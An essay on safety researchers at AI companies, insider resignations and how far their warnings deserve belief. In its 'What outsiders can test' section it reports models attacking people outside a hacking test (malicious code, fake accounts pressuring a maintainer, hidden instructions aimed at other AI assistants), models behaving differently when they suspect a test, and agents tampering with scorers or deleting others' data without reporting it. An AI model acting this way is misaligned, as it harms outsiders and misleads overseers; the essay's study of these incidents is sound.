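Access at an AI company means seeing unreleased models, using the company's computers and attending the meetings where managers decide on a release. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff in October 2026 showed how quickly people can lose that access. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September, wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press but express fear in private (reprinted in Revkin, 2026, *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*). If Coxon is right, some people are already softening their warnings to protect their positions or their company.

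Matias suggests that "safety" and "alignment" may be the AI equivalents of "stability". Alignment can mean that a model does what its user asks, which makes it easier to sell. It can also mean that a system far more capable than people would not act against them. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that more powerful models are usually better at following users' intentions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). A team could therefore report steady progress on alignment in the first sense while the second problem remains unsolved. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, distinguishes between the two, saying that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" and no reliable way to align these systems.

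Other words imply that the race is a given. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal, which Revkin quotes, that many of his colleagues say "crunchtime" and "endgame" when they discuss the approach of self-improving models. Someone who talks this way has already accepted that the race will continue to its end, so a proposal to stop it will sound unrealistic to them, as disarmament did to the arms controllers.

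An AI researcher may think that a less careful person would take her job if she left, and her company may think that a less careful competitor would take its place if it stopped. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as people who understand the danger but believe that nobody else will act responsibly. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped to justify pushing ahead. Atomic-era scientists also had a foreign rival, but no competing American companies to worry about.

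Allowing development but not deployment is also a worse compromise for AI than it was for missile defence, because an AI model can do harm before it is released, while a missile that exists only as a design cannot. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, and a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. A safety researcher who wins a delay in release but accepts continued training may leave much of the danger in place.

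### The argument that safety work speeds the race

Some critics think that safety researchers at frontier companies do harm even when their work succeeds. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Companies struggle to sell models that behave badly.
2. Safety researchers make models behave better.
3. Their work therefore helps a company release models sooner and earn more from them.
4. The company spends the extra money on more powerful models, and its competitors respond.
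5. This extra speed adds more danger than the safety work removes.
6. Safety work at a frontier company therefore makes a disaster more likely.

History gives some support to the first four claims. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements about which behaviour is better. OpenAI later used this method to turn a text-predicting model into ChatGPT, whose success intensified the commercial race.

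It is much harder to show that the extra speed adds more danger than the work removes. Suppose that each month of preparation lowers the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, and that one team's work lowers it by 0.2 points. The team then does more good than harm unless it brings dangerous models forward by more than two months. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But if a six-week pause at a leading company delays dangerous capabilities by only days, as the AI Futures Project estimates, one safety team is unlikely to speed up the field by months. The combined effect of many teams over a decade could be much larger.

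The answer also depends on the kind of work. A better method for making chatbots polite and obedient directly helps sales. A test that can block a release, or an investigation of an accident, usually slows the company down. Safety researchers who worry about speeding up the race can choose the second kind of project, if their managers let them.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, makes a more modest claim in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He writes that safety efforts at the companies are not slowing a dangerous race enough, because they sometimes conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. That could be true even if safety work does no harm, in which case it would be a reason to look for more effective work, possibly outside the company.

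### The argument that leaving makes things worse

Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, describes how the choice looks to many safety researchers. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that they feel trapped. If they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. The case for staying has these steps:

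1. The company will go on building more powerful models whether or not a particular researcher stays.
2. If she leaves, someone less careful will do her job, or nobody will.
3. Her job includes decisions in which greater care makes a real difference.
4. She couldn't do more good somewhere else.
5. She should therefore stay.

At a large company, the first step is nearly always true. The second is true of only some jobs, because many capable people who care about safety apply to these companies, and a replacement might be just as careful. The third is false for anyone whose advice managers can ignore without consequence.

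People who rely on the argument often don't address the fourth step. METR, government testing offices and universities need people who understand frontier models, and most AI researchers have more employers like these to choose from than nuclear weapons designers had.

The argument can also justify staying indefinitely, because however dangerous the work becomes, a researcher can usually imagine someone worse doing it. Bethe used a version of this argument to explain why he had worked on the hydrogen bomb after opposing it. He said that somebody else would have done the work if he had refused, and that at Los Alamos he might still be "a force for disarmament". He added that he sometimes wished he were a more consistent idealist. A researcher who stays for this reason needs to decide in advance what would make her leave.

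### Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos early in 1944 because he feared a German bomb. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled hearing General Groves say at dinner that March that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up its own programme, so he asked to leave, and he left on Christmas Eve. Histories usually call him the only scientist who quit the project for reasons of conscience.

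Security officers had a file accusing Joseph Rotblat of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He showed that parts of it were false, but he still had to agree not to discuss his reasons for leaving the Manhattan Project with his colleagues. They heard that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland.

Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb, and it couldn't start a debate because hardly anyone knew it was a protest. It probably did no harm either, since he had no say in how the government would use the weapon and so left no such decisions to someone less careful. He recalled that a few of the colleagues who stayed agreed with him but feared for their careers. He wrote this 40 years later, as a well-known campaigner, so the lessons he had drawn may have biased his memory.

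Rotblat's departure had more influence in the long run. He moved into medical physics and in 1957 helped found the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists could discuss arms control privately. Ideas they exchanged there later helped both the test ban and the missile defence treaty. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash. Building this role took him more than a decade, which is longer than many AI researchers think they have.

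### The resignations of 2026

Coxon could say publicly why he was leaving. After three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Within days his post had more than 115 million views, by Mills's count. He left after four months at Anthropic, about two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. He objected that a company under pressure to race will eventually have to cut corners.

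The argument about less careful replacements hardly applies to him, because his job was to make models more capable. If Anthropic replaced him with someone equally good, the models would be about as dangerous as before, and if it couldn't, its progress would slow slightly. Neither outcome would weaken the company's safety team.

Two of his colleagues endorsed much of what he said and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He also said that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one, as Nolan reports. Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees were more worried, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

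Marks explains the trap well, but he doesn't show that staying helps anyone escape it. Hubinger has a better case for staying, since his job is to work on the problem he says nobody has solved. Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, points out that Hubinger has worked on such problems for almost a decade, since long before there was money in language models. Both men said these things while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so they were not simply protecting its valuation. Still, a company can benefit from tolerating such frankness, because it looks honest without having to change anything else. Matias found a similar parallel in Wilson's book, where insiders mildly criticize an industry in public and continue to profit from it.

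David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in October is a harder case. He had worked there for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). His successor may write less candid reports, but safety reports also help a company launch its products, because they reassure customers and officials that someone has checked. An honest author can therefore improve each report and still make the launches easier.

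Robinson called his colleagues smart and hard-working and didn't blame them. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him saying that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", an approach he thinks no longer works now that AI is so capable. He wants AI companies to copy the layered backups and slow planning of nuclear power plants, so that a single mistake can't cause a disaster. He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the "culture is broken". OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure that its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage.

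That same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. Researchers who stay can fairly credit this to having people inside who run such tests. Robinson could answer that a company with a sound culture would catch problems before a finished model is waiting for release.

A few days later Bengio asked safety-minded employees to leave. He wrote that he had once fallen into motivated reasoning, believing whatever let him continue the work he loved. He granted that staff have real reasons to stay, above all their access to information and resources. He rejected the claims that America must get ahead of China and each company ahead of the others, arguing that no country or company is ready to build such AI safely.

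Bengio also quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who have accepted the race, put their heads down and try to make their own work as safe as possible. Co-optation would look much like this from the inside. But they might be right that they can do nothing better, and their mood alone doesn't show whether they are.

Bengio has an interest in the outcome too, since he runs LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safe AI, and uses the essay to recruit for it. His advice would also remove safety staff first, and if everyone who worries about disaster leaves while everyone else stays, the company loses its internal critics and little else. Researchers who leave one by one may gain no more say over policy than the scientists who drifted away from Los Alamos after the war, unless they go somewhere that can put pressure on the companies.

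Benton chose such a place when he left Anthropic for METR, hoping to show that independent checks are possible. He doubts that governments will restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see how fast it is advancing. His plan still depends on people inside the companies, since an evaluator needs them to supply honest data and explain it.

Whether to stay depends mainly on the job. A researcher who builds more capable models and shares Coxon's fears has a weak case for staying. The case is much stronger for someone who can block a release and has used that power. A safety researcher whose advice managers routinely ignore would probably do more good working for an evaluator or in government.

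### Private employment and the signs of co-optation

On balance, private employment strengthens the lesson about co-optation. Shares give researchers a bigger financial stake than most physicists had, and competition gives them a ready reason to continue. But it is also easier to leave a private employer. Benton, for example, could leave Anthropic and keep working on frontier AI. The lesson for AI researchers is therefore more about noticing when to leave than about avoiding companies.

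Neither owning shares nor staying in the job proves that a researcher has been absorbed, and public criticism doesn't prove the opposite. Better signs are ones that outsiders, or the researcher's friends, can check against a record:

- She wrote down what would make her object or resign, it happened, and she then revised the condition.
- Whatever the evidence, her recommendation is more of the work that her employer already wants to do.
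- She can't name a decision that went differently because of her and cost the company something.
- She calls a pause or a treaty unrealistic but has never looked closely at how one might work.
- She tells friends that the risk is much greater than she says in public.

The first sign can also apply to a company. Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Its decision in November to postpone a training run was a real sacrifice, which counts in its favour. Safety researchers who joined because of the pledge were still acting as a restraint if they objected when the company dropped it, or got something specific in exchange. If they decided that the pledge had never been very important, they should ask themselves whether they thought so when they joined.

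## When an insider's warning deserves belief

Researchers at an AI company can warn the public whether they stay or leave, but most listeners can't see the models or documents behind the warning. They have to decide how far to trust someone whose job, shares or reputation may depend on the answer. Four different things can give them grounds for belief:

- inside knowledge: the speaker has seen evidence that listeners haven't
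- lack of personal stake: the speaker gains nothing if people believe the warning
- agreement among experts: people who studied the question separately came to the same view
- claims others can check: someone else can test what the speaker says

When others can check a claim, it hardly matters who made it or why. Motives matter most when listeners have only the speaker's word.

In 1945 the atomic scientists had inside knowledge and no shares to protect, though some later advisers had clients in the weapons business that their readers didn't know about. Hiroshima had proved that the bomb worked, so nobody had to take a physicist's word for it. Later disputes were harder to settle, because secrecy kept outsiders from checking most claims about new weapons, and the experts disagreed in public. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear testing from more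 than 9,000 scientists, while Edward Teller argued that fallout did little harm and that the Soviet Union could cheat on a ban. When the Senate held hearings on the test ban treaty in 1963, the director of Los Alamos supported it and the director of Livermore opposed it. Both knew the secret data, so a senator who wasn't a physicist had little basis for choosing between them. The Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19, but the dispute weakened scientists' influence as a group, because each side could now cite a distinguished physicist who agreed with it.

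### What AI insiders know and what they own

Researchers at frontier AI companies know things that nobody outside can know yet. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier and Bharat Chandar (2026) point out that OpenAI's researchers use models months ahead of the public ones. AI agents there do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. Companies are also disclosing less. Lynch (2026) reports in *Inside the AI Index* that the average score on an index of openness about training data, computing power, capabilities and risks fell from 58 to 40 in a year. The makers of the most capable models often disclosed the least.

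Inside knowledge supports some statements better than others. A tester who says that a model failed a safety test before release is reporting something she saw. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, he is making a judgement. His access helps him make it, but nothing in Anthropic's files settles the question, and an outsider who knows the same arguments could reasonably reach a different number.

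A researcher who owns shares in her employer has a financial reason to reassure the public, so her reassurance is weak evidence and a warning from her is stronger. Suppose that Marta, the hypothetical researcher with 48,000 stock units and 20,000 options, had stayed at her company and warned the public from there. If her warning lowered the $83 share price by 5%, her holdings would lose about $282,000 in value.

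An insider's warning deserves extra belief only if it hurts the company. A warning that the company's next model may be too powerful to control can also sound like an advertisement, and investors may like it. A warning that managers cut a test short to meet a launch date doesn't appeal to investors in that way.

### How far AI researchers agree

In October 2023, Katja Grace, who also assessed Szilard's secrecy campaign, and her colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers on this question. They received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and 38% to 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Only about 15% of those invited took part, so the sample may not represent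 the field.

Severin Field and colleagues ran a smaller survey in 2025 to study why experts disagree. Of the 111 AI experts they questioned, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Some of them might worry more if they knew the arguments. But it may also be that worried people read more about safety, in which case teaching the others would change little.

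Both surveys predate the break-in at Hugging Face and the rapid progress of 2026, so opinion may have changed. They still give a better picture of expert opinion than a debate between one alarmed expert and one calm one. AI researchers disagree widely about the size of the risk, but at least half of those in the 2023 survey put the chance of a disaster for the whole human species at 5% or more. An official can conclude that the question deserves serious attention without knowing whether the right number is 5% or 20%, though people who disagree about the number may reasonably want different laws.

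### What outsiders can test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the model attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI had asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access and without Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations.

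In the worst run, the AI submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. It also planted hidden instructions to trick other AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) calls this a serious incident, although it caused no harm.

Mythos 5 had called the people it attacked "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. To find out whether this was a simple mistake, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let Mythos 5 continue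 or asked it directly about the maintainer.

After about four such additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would do harm and was outside the task. Yet with 16 additions, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. A company therefore can't show that a model is safe by asking it what it would do.

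Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how common the behaviour was. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Developer | Attempted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
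| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The low figures are less reassuring than they look. When GPT-5.5 held back, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, not harm, so it might have attacked if attacking had been easier. Anthropic's models newer than Mythos 5 may have behaved well because they suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which considered that possibility in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's high figure is also doubtful, because it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fake and might have been more careful with real people.

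XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. In their own report, Järviniemi and colleagues write only that they can't tell which. They lack information about how the companies trained the models, which would help settle the question.

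AISI also had access that most outsiders lack. It could read the models' full reasoning and run them without their safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic shared its own findings during the investigation. AISI is passing the transcripts to METR for an independent review, so METR will be able to correct both AISI and Anthropic.

Gray Swan, an AI safety firm, measures a more ordinary fault in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often AI agents cheat on the tasks people give them. The firm runs each model through 25 scenarios and repeats every variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted 9,100 MB that another team was using and didn't report it.

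In Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and the older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven lowest rates all belonged to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A customer can use these figures to compare companies without relying on the companies' own claims. But the customer has to trust Gray Swan, which keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data.

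A low cheating rate doesn't rule out other kinds of bad behaviour. GPT-6 Astra, which came out about ten weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra, tried to attack outsiders in almost a third of AISI's runs. The two results come from different versions and very different tasks, so they don't contradict each other, but an official who had seen only one of them would have a poor picture of OpenAI's models. Cheating also makes other tests less reliable, because a model that cheats can seem more skilled than it is. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

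Outsiders usually can't test unreleased models, watch how a company uses them internally or find out which warnings managers ignored. The public also can't check results from the American government's classified tests. Insiders' warnings are most useful on these subjects, where they are also hardest to check. An insider can make her warning easier to believe by including a detail that an auditor could confirm, such as the date of a test or the name of the committee that saw the result.

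### Independent experts and public trust

Someone has to explain test results to officials, ideally a person who understands frontier models but doesn't depend on a company that sells them. Hans Bethe's post at Cornell gave him this kind of independence. Frazier and Chandar, both academics, describe friends and colleagues leaving prestigious universities for AI companies, and fear that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what those companies build. Frazier and Chandar chose to stay, so they have a personal reason to think that university experts matter. But their concern about access doesn't depend on that, because a professor who sees a model only after its release is months behind the people she is supposed to check.

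The number of new AI PhDs who took university jobs in the United States and Canada rose between 2022 and 2024. That will help in time, but a new graduate can't immediately replace a senior professor whom officials know and trust. Foreign experts are also less likely to fill the gap than they used to be. Lynch reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year.

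Polls suggest that Americans trust scientists much more than they trust AI companies. In October 2024, the Pew Research Center found that 76% of American adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. In another Pew survey that year, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In the international survey that Lynch cites, only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI, the lowest share in any country surveyed.

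Pew also asked AI experts about the companies, and 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in them, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Company experts may have seen good practices that professors don't know about. They may also have grown loyal to their employers, or have taken the job because they already trusted the industry. We can't separate these explanations using the poll, but it shows that a panel's verdict on AI companies could depend on where its members work.

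An AI researcher at a company is both a scientist and an employee, and none of these polls measured whether people trust her as a scientist or as an employee. The polls also measure whom people believe, which can differ from whom they *should* believe.

### How much a warning should change an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the right size for a change of mind when new evidence arrives. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain company is unsafe, meaning that it will release a model it can't control. If the company is unsafe, the probability that an insider warns the public is 0.5. If it is safe, the probability is 0.1, since insiders can be mistaken or hold a grudge. All these numbers are invented. After a warning, the chance that the company is unsafe is:

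(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.10 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 56%

Of 100 such companies, 20 would be unsafe and 80 safe. Ten of the unsafe companies and eight of the safe ones would each produce a warning, so ten of the 18 warnings would come from unsafe companies.

If warnings bring fame, donations or a better job, insiders at a safe company might warn with probability 0.4. A warning would then raise the estimate only from 20% to about 24%. If insiders instead risk losing their shares and careers by speaking, they might warn with probability 0.05 at an unsafe company and 0.01 at a safe one. Silence would then lower the estimate only to about 19%.

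| Situation | Warning if unsafe | Warning if safe | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking costs little and earns little | 0.5 | 0.1 | 56% | 12% |
| Warnings bring rewards | 0.5 | 0.4 | 24% | 17% |
| Speaking is very costly | 0.05 | 0.01 | 56% | 19% |

The strength of a warning as evidence depends on how many times more likely it is at an unsafe company than at a safe one. In the first and last rows it is five times more likely, so a warning is equally strong evidence in both. Penalties for speaking make warnings rare, so silence is no longer reassuring. OpenAI used to threaten to take back the vested shares of former staff who wouldn't promise silence, so the public could learn almost nothing from how few of them complained.

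A warning can also be more convincing when insiders have a lot to lose by speaking out, if that discourages people with weak evidence more than people with strong evidence. If the probability of a warning fell to 0.002 at a safe company but stayed at 0.05 at an unsafe one, a single warning would raise the estimated probability that the company is unsafe to 86%. Jacob Coxon's decision to give up his Anthropic shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong.

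Two warnings, each five times as likely at an unsafe company as at a safe one, would also raise the estimate to 86%, but only if the two people reached their views independently. If both had read the same alarming memo, the second warning would add very little. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* work for a handful of companies, read the same research and knew that their colleagues were signing, so their more than a thousand signatures are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent opinions would be.

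### The executives' calls for a slowdown

Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that on 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down, and that leaders of other large AI companies, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, soon added their support.

Amodei gave two reasons. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face had frightened him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet by infecting computers and controlling them together, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought a 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them. He wrote that an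 extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like that of employees, an idea he compared to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Democratic governments and companies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. At the end of November, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles:

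- companies must assess the risks of their models
- others must test and audit the models
- outside evaluators must work inside the companies
- a speed limit must prevent AI from fully taking over the building of its successors
- the whole frontier must advance at a controlled pace

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) is frustrated that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint is fair, and it shows that a listener can accept Amodei's warning and still reject his optimism.

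Trump adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry, or its largest companies, gets regulators to serve its interests, for example through rules that only established companies can afford to follow. Karpf had raised a related objection in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doubted that the industry should police itself, even if Amodei's concern was genuine.

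Executives have reasons to call for a slowdown even if their models are safe. The leading company keeps its place if everyone slows down together, its competitors can catch up if it slows down more than they do, and all of them look responsible. Amodei wrote that coordination would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A call that requires so little sacrifice resembles the rewarded warning in the example, which raised the estimate only from 20% to 24%.

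The September call came with one unilateral commitment, to let outside evaluators into Anthropic, and they have since started work. In November Amodei also announced that Anthropic would postpone its next big training run. He did so 11 days after the company's shares began trading, when bad news could have hurt the price. The November call therefore deserves more weight than the September one, although Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay. Support from other executives counts for less unless their companies also gave something up.

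The charge of regulatory capture also affects some of Amodei's claims more than others. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, so nobody has to rely on him to know what the agents did. METR has also assessed how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, though outsiders can't see all of its evidence. The forecast about the internet rests on Amodei's judgement, so it warrants the most skepticism because of his position.

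One way to judge his proposed rules is by which companies they would hurt most. Risk assessments and resident evaluators would cost Anthropic a tiny part of its revenue but might be a serious burden for a small company. That objection would be much weaker if the law applied only above a certain revenue or amount of computing power, as parts of California's SB 53 do. A speed limit is harder to assess. It would hold back the company with the best model for AI research, which may be Anthropic, but it could also stop anyone from overtaking that company. Sacks isn't neutral on any of this, since he had promoted the voluntary White House accord.

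Chatbot subscribers took the suspicion about motives to court on 18 September, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Their worry makes economic sense. If competitors agree to improve their products more slowly, each can spend less on research without losing customers, who get a worse product for the same money, so executives could want a slowdown even if AI were perfectly safe.

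But similar public statements don't by themselves prove an agreement, and American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a new rule. Amodei had written that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he asked for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety. Someone who publicly asks for permission to coordinate is less likely to have already done so secretly, though the request doesn't rule it out. Altman said safety work need not wait for an exemption. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

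Guidance would also help people who want to know what the executives think. If company lawyers respond to the suit by telling executives not to discuss a slowdown, their silence will reveal as little about their views as the silence of an employee who could lose her shares for speaking. Officials would then have to learn about the danger from someone else, such as the companies' internal evaluators, if their contracts allow them to report what they find.
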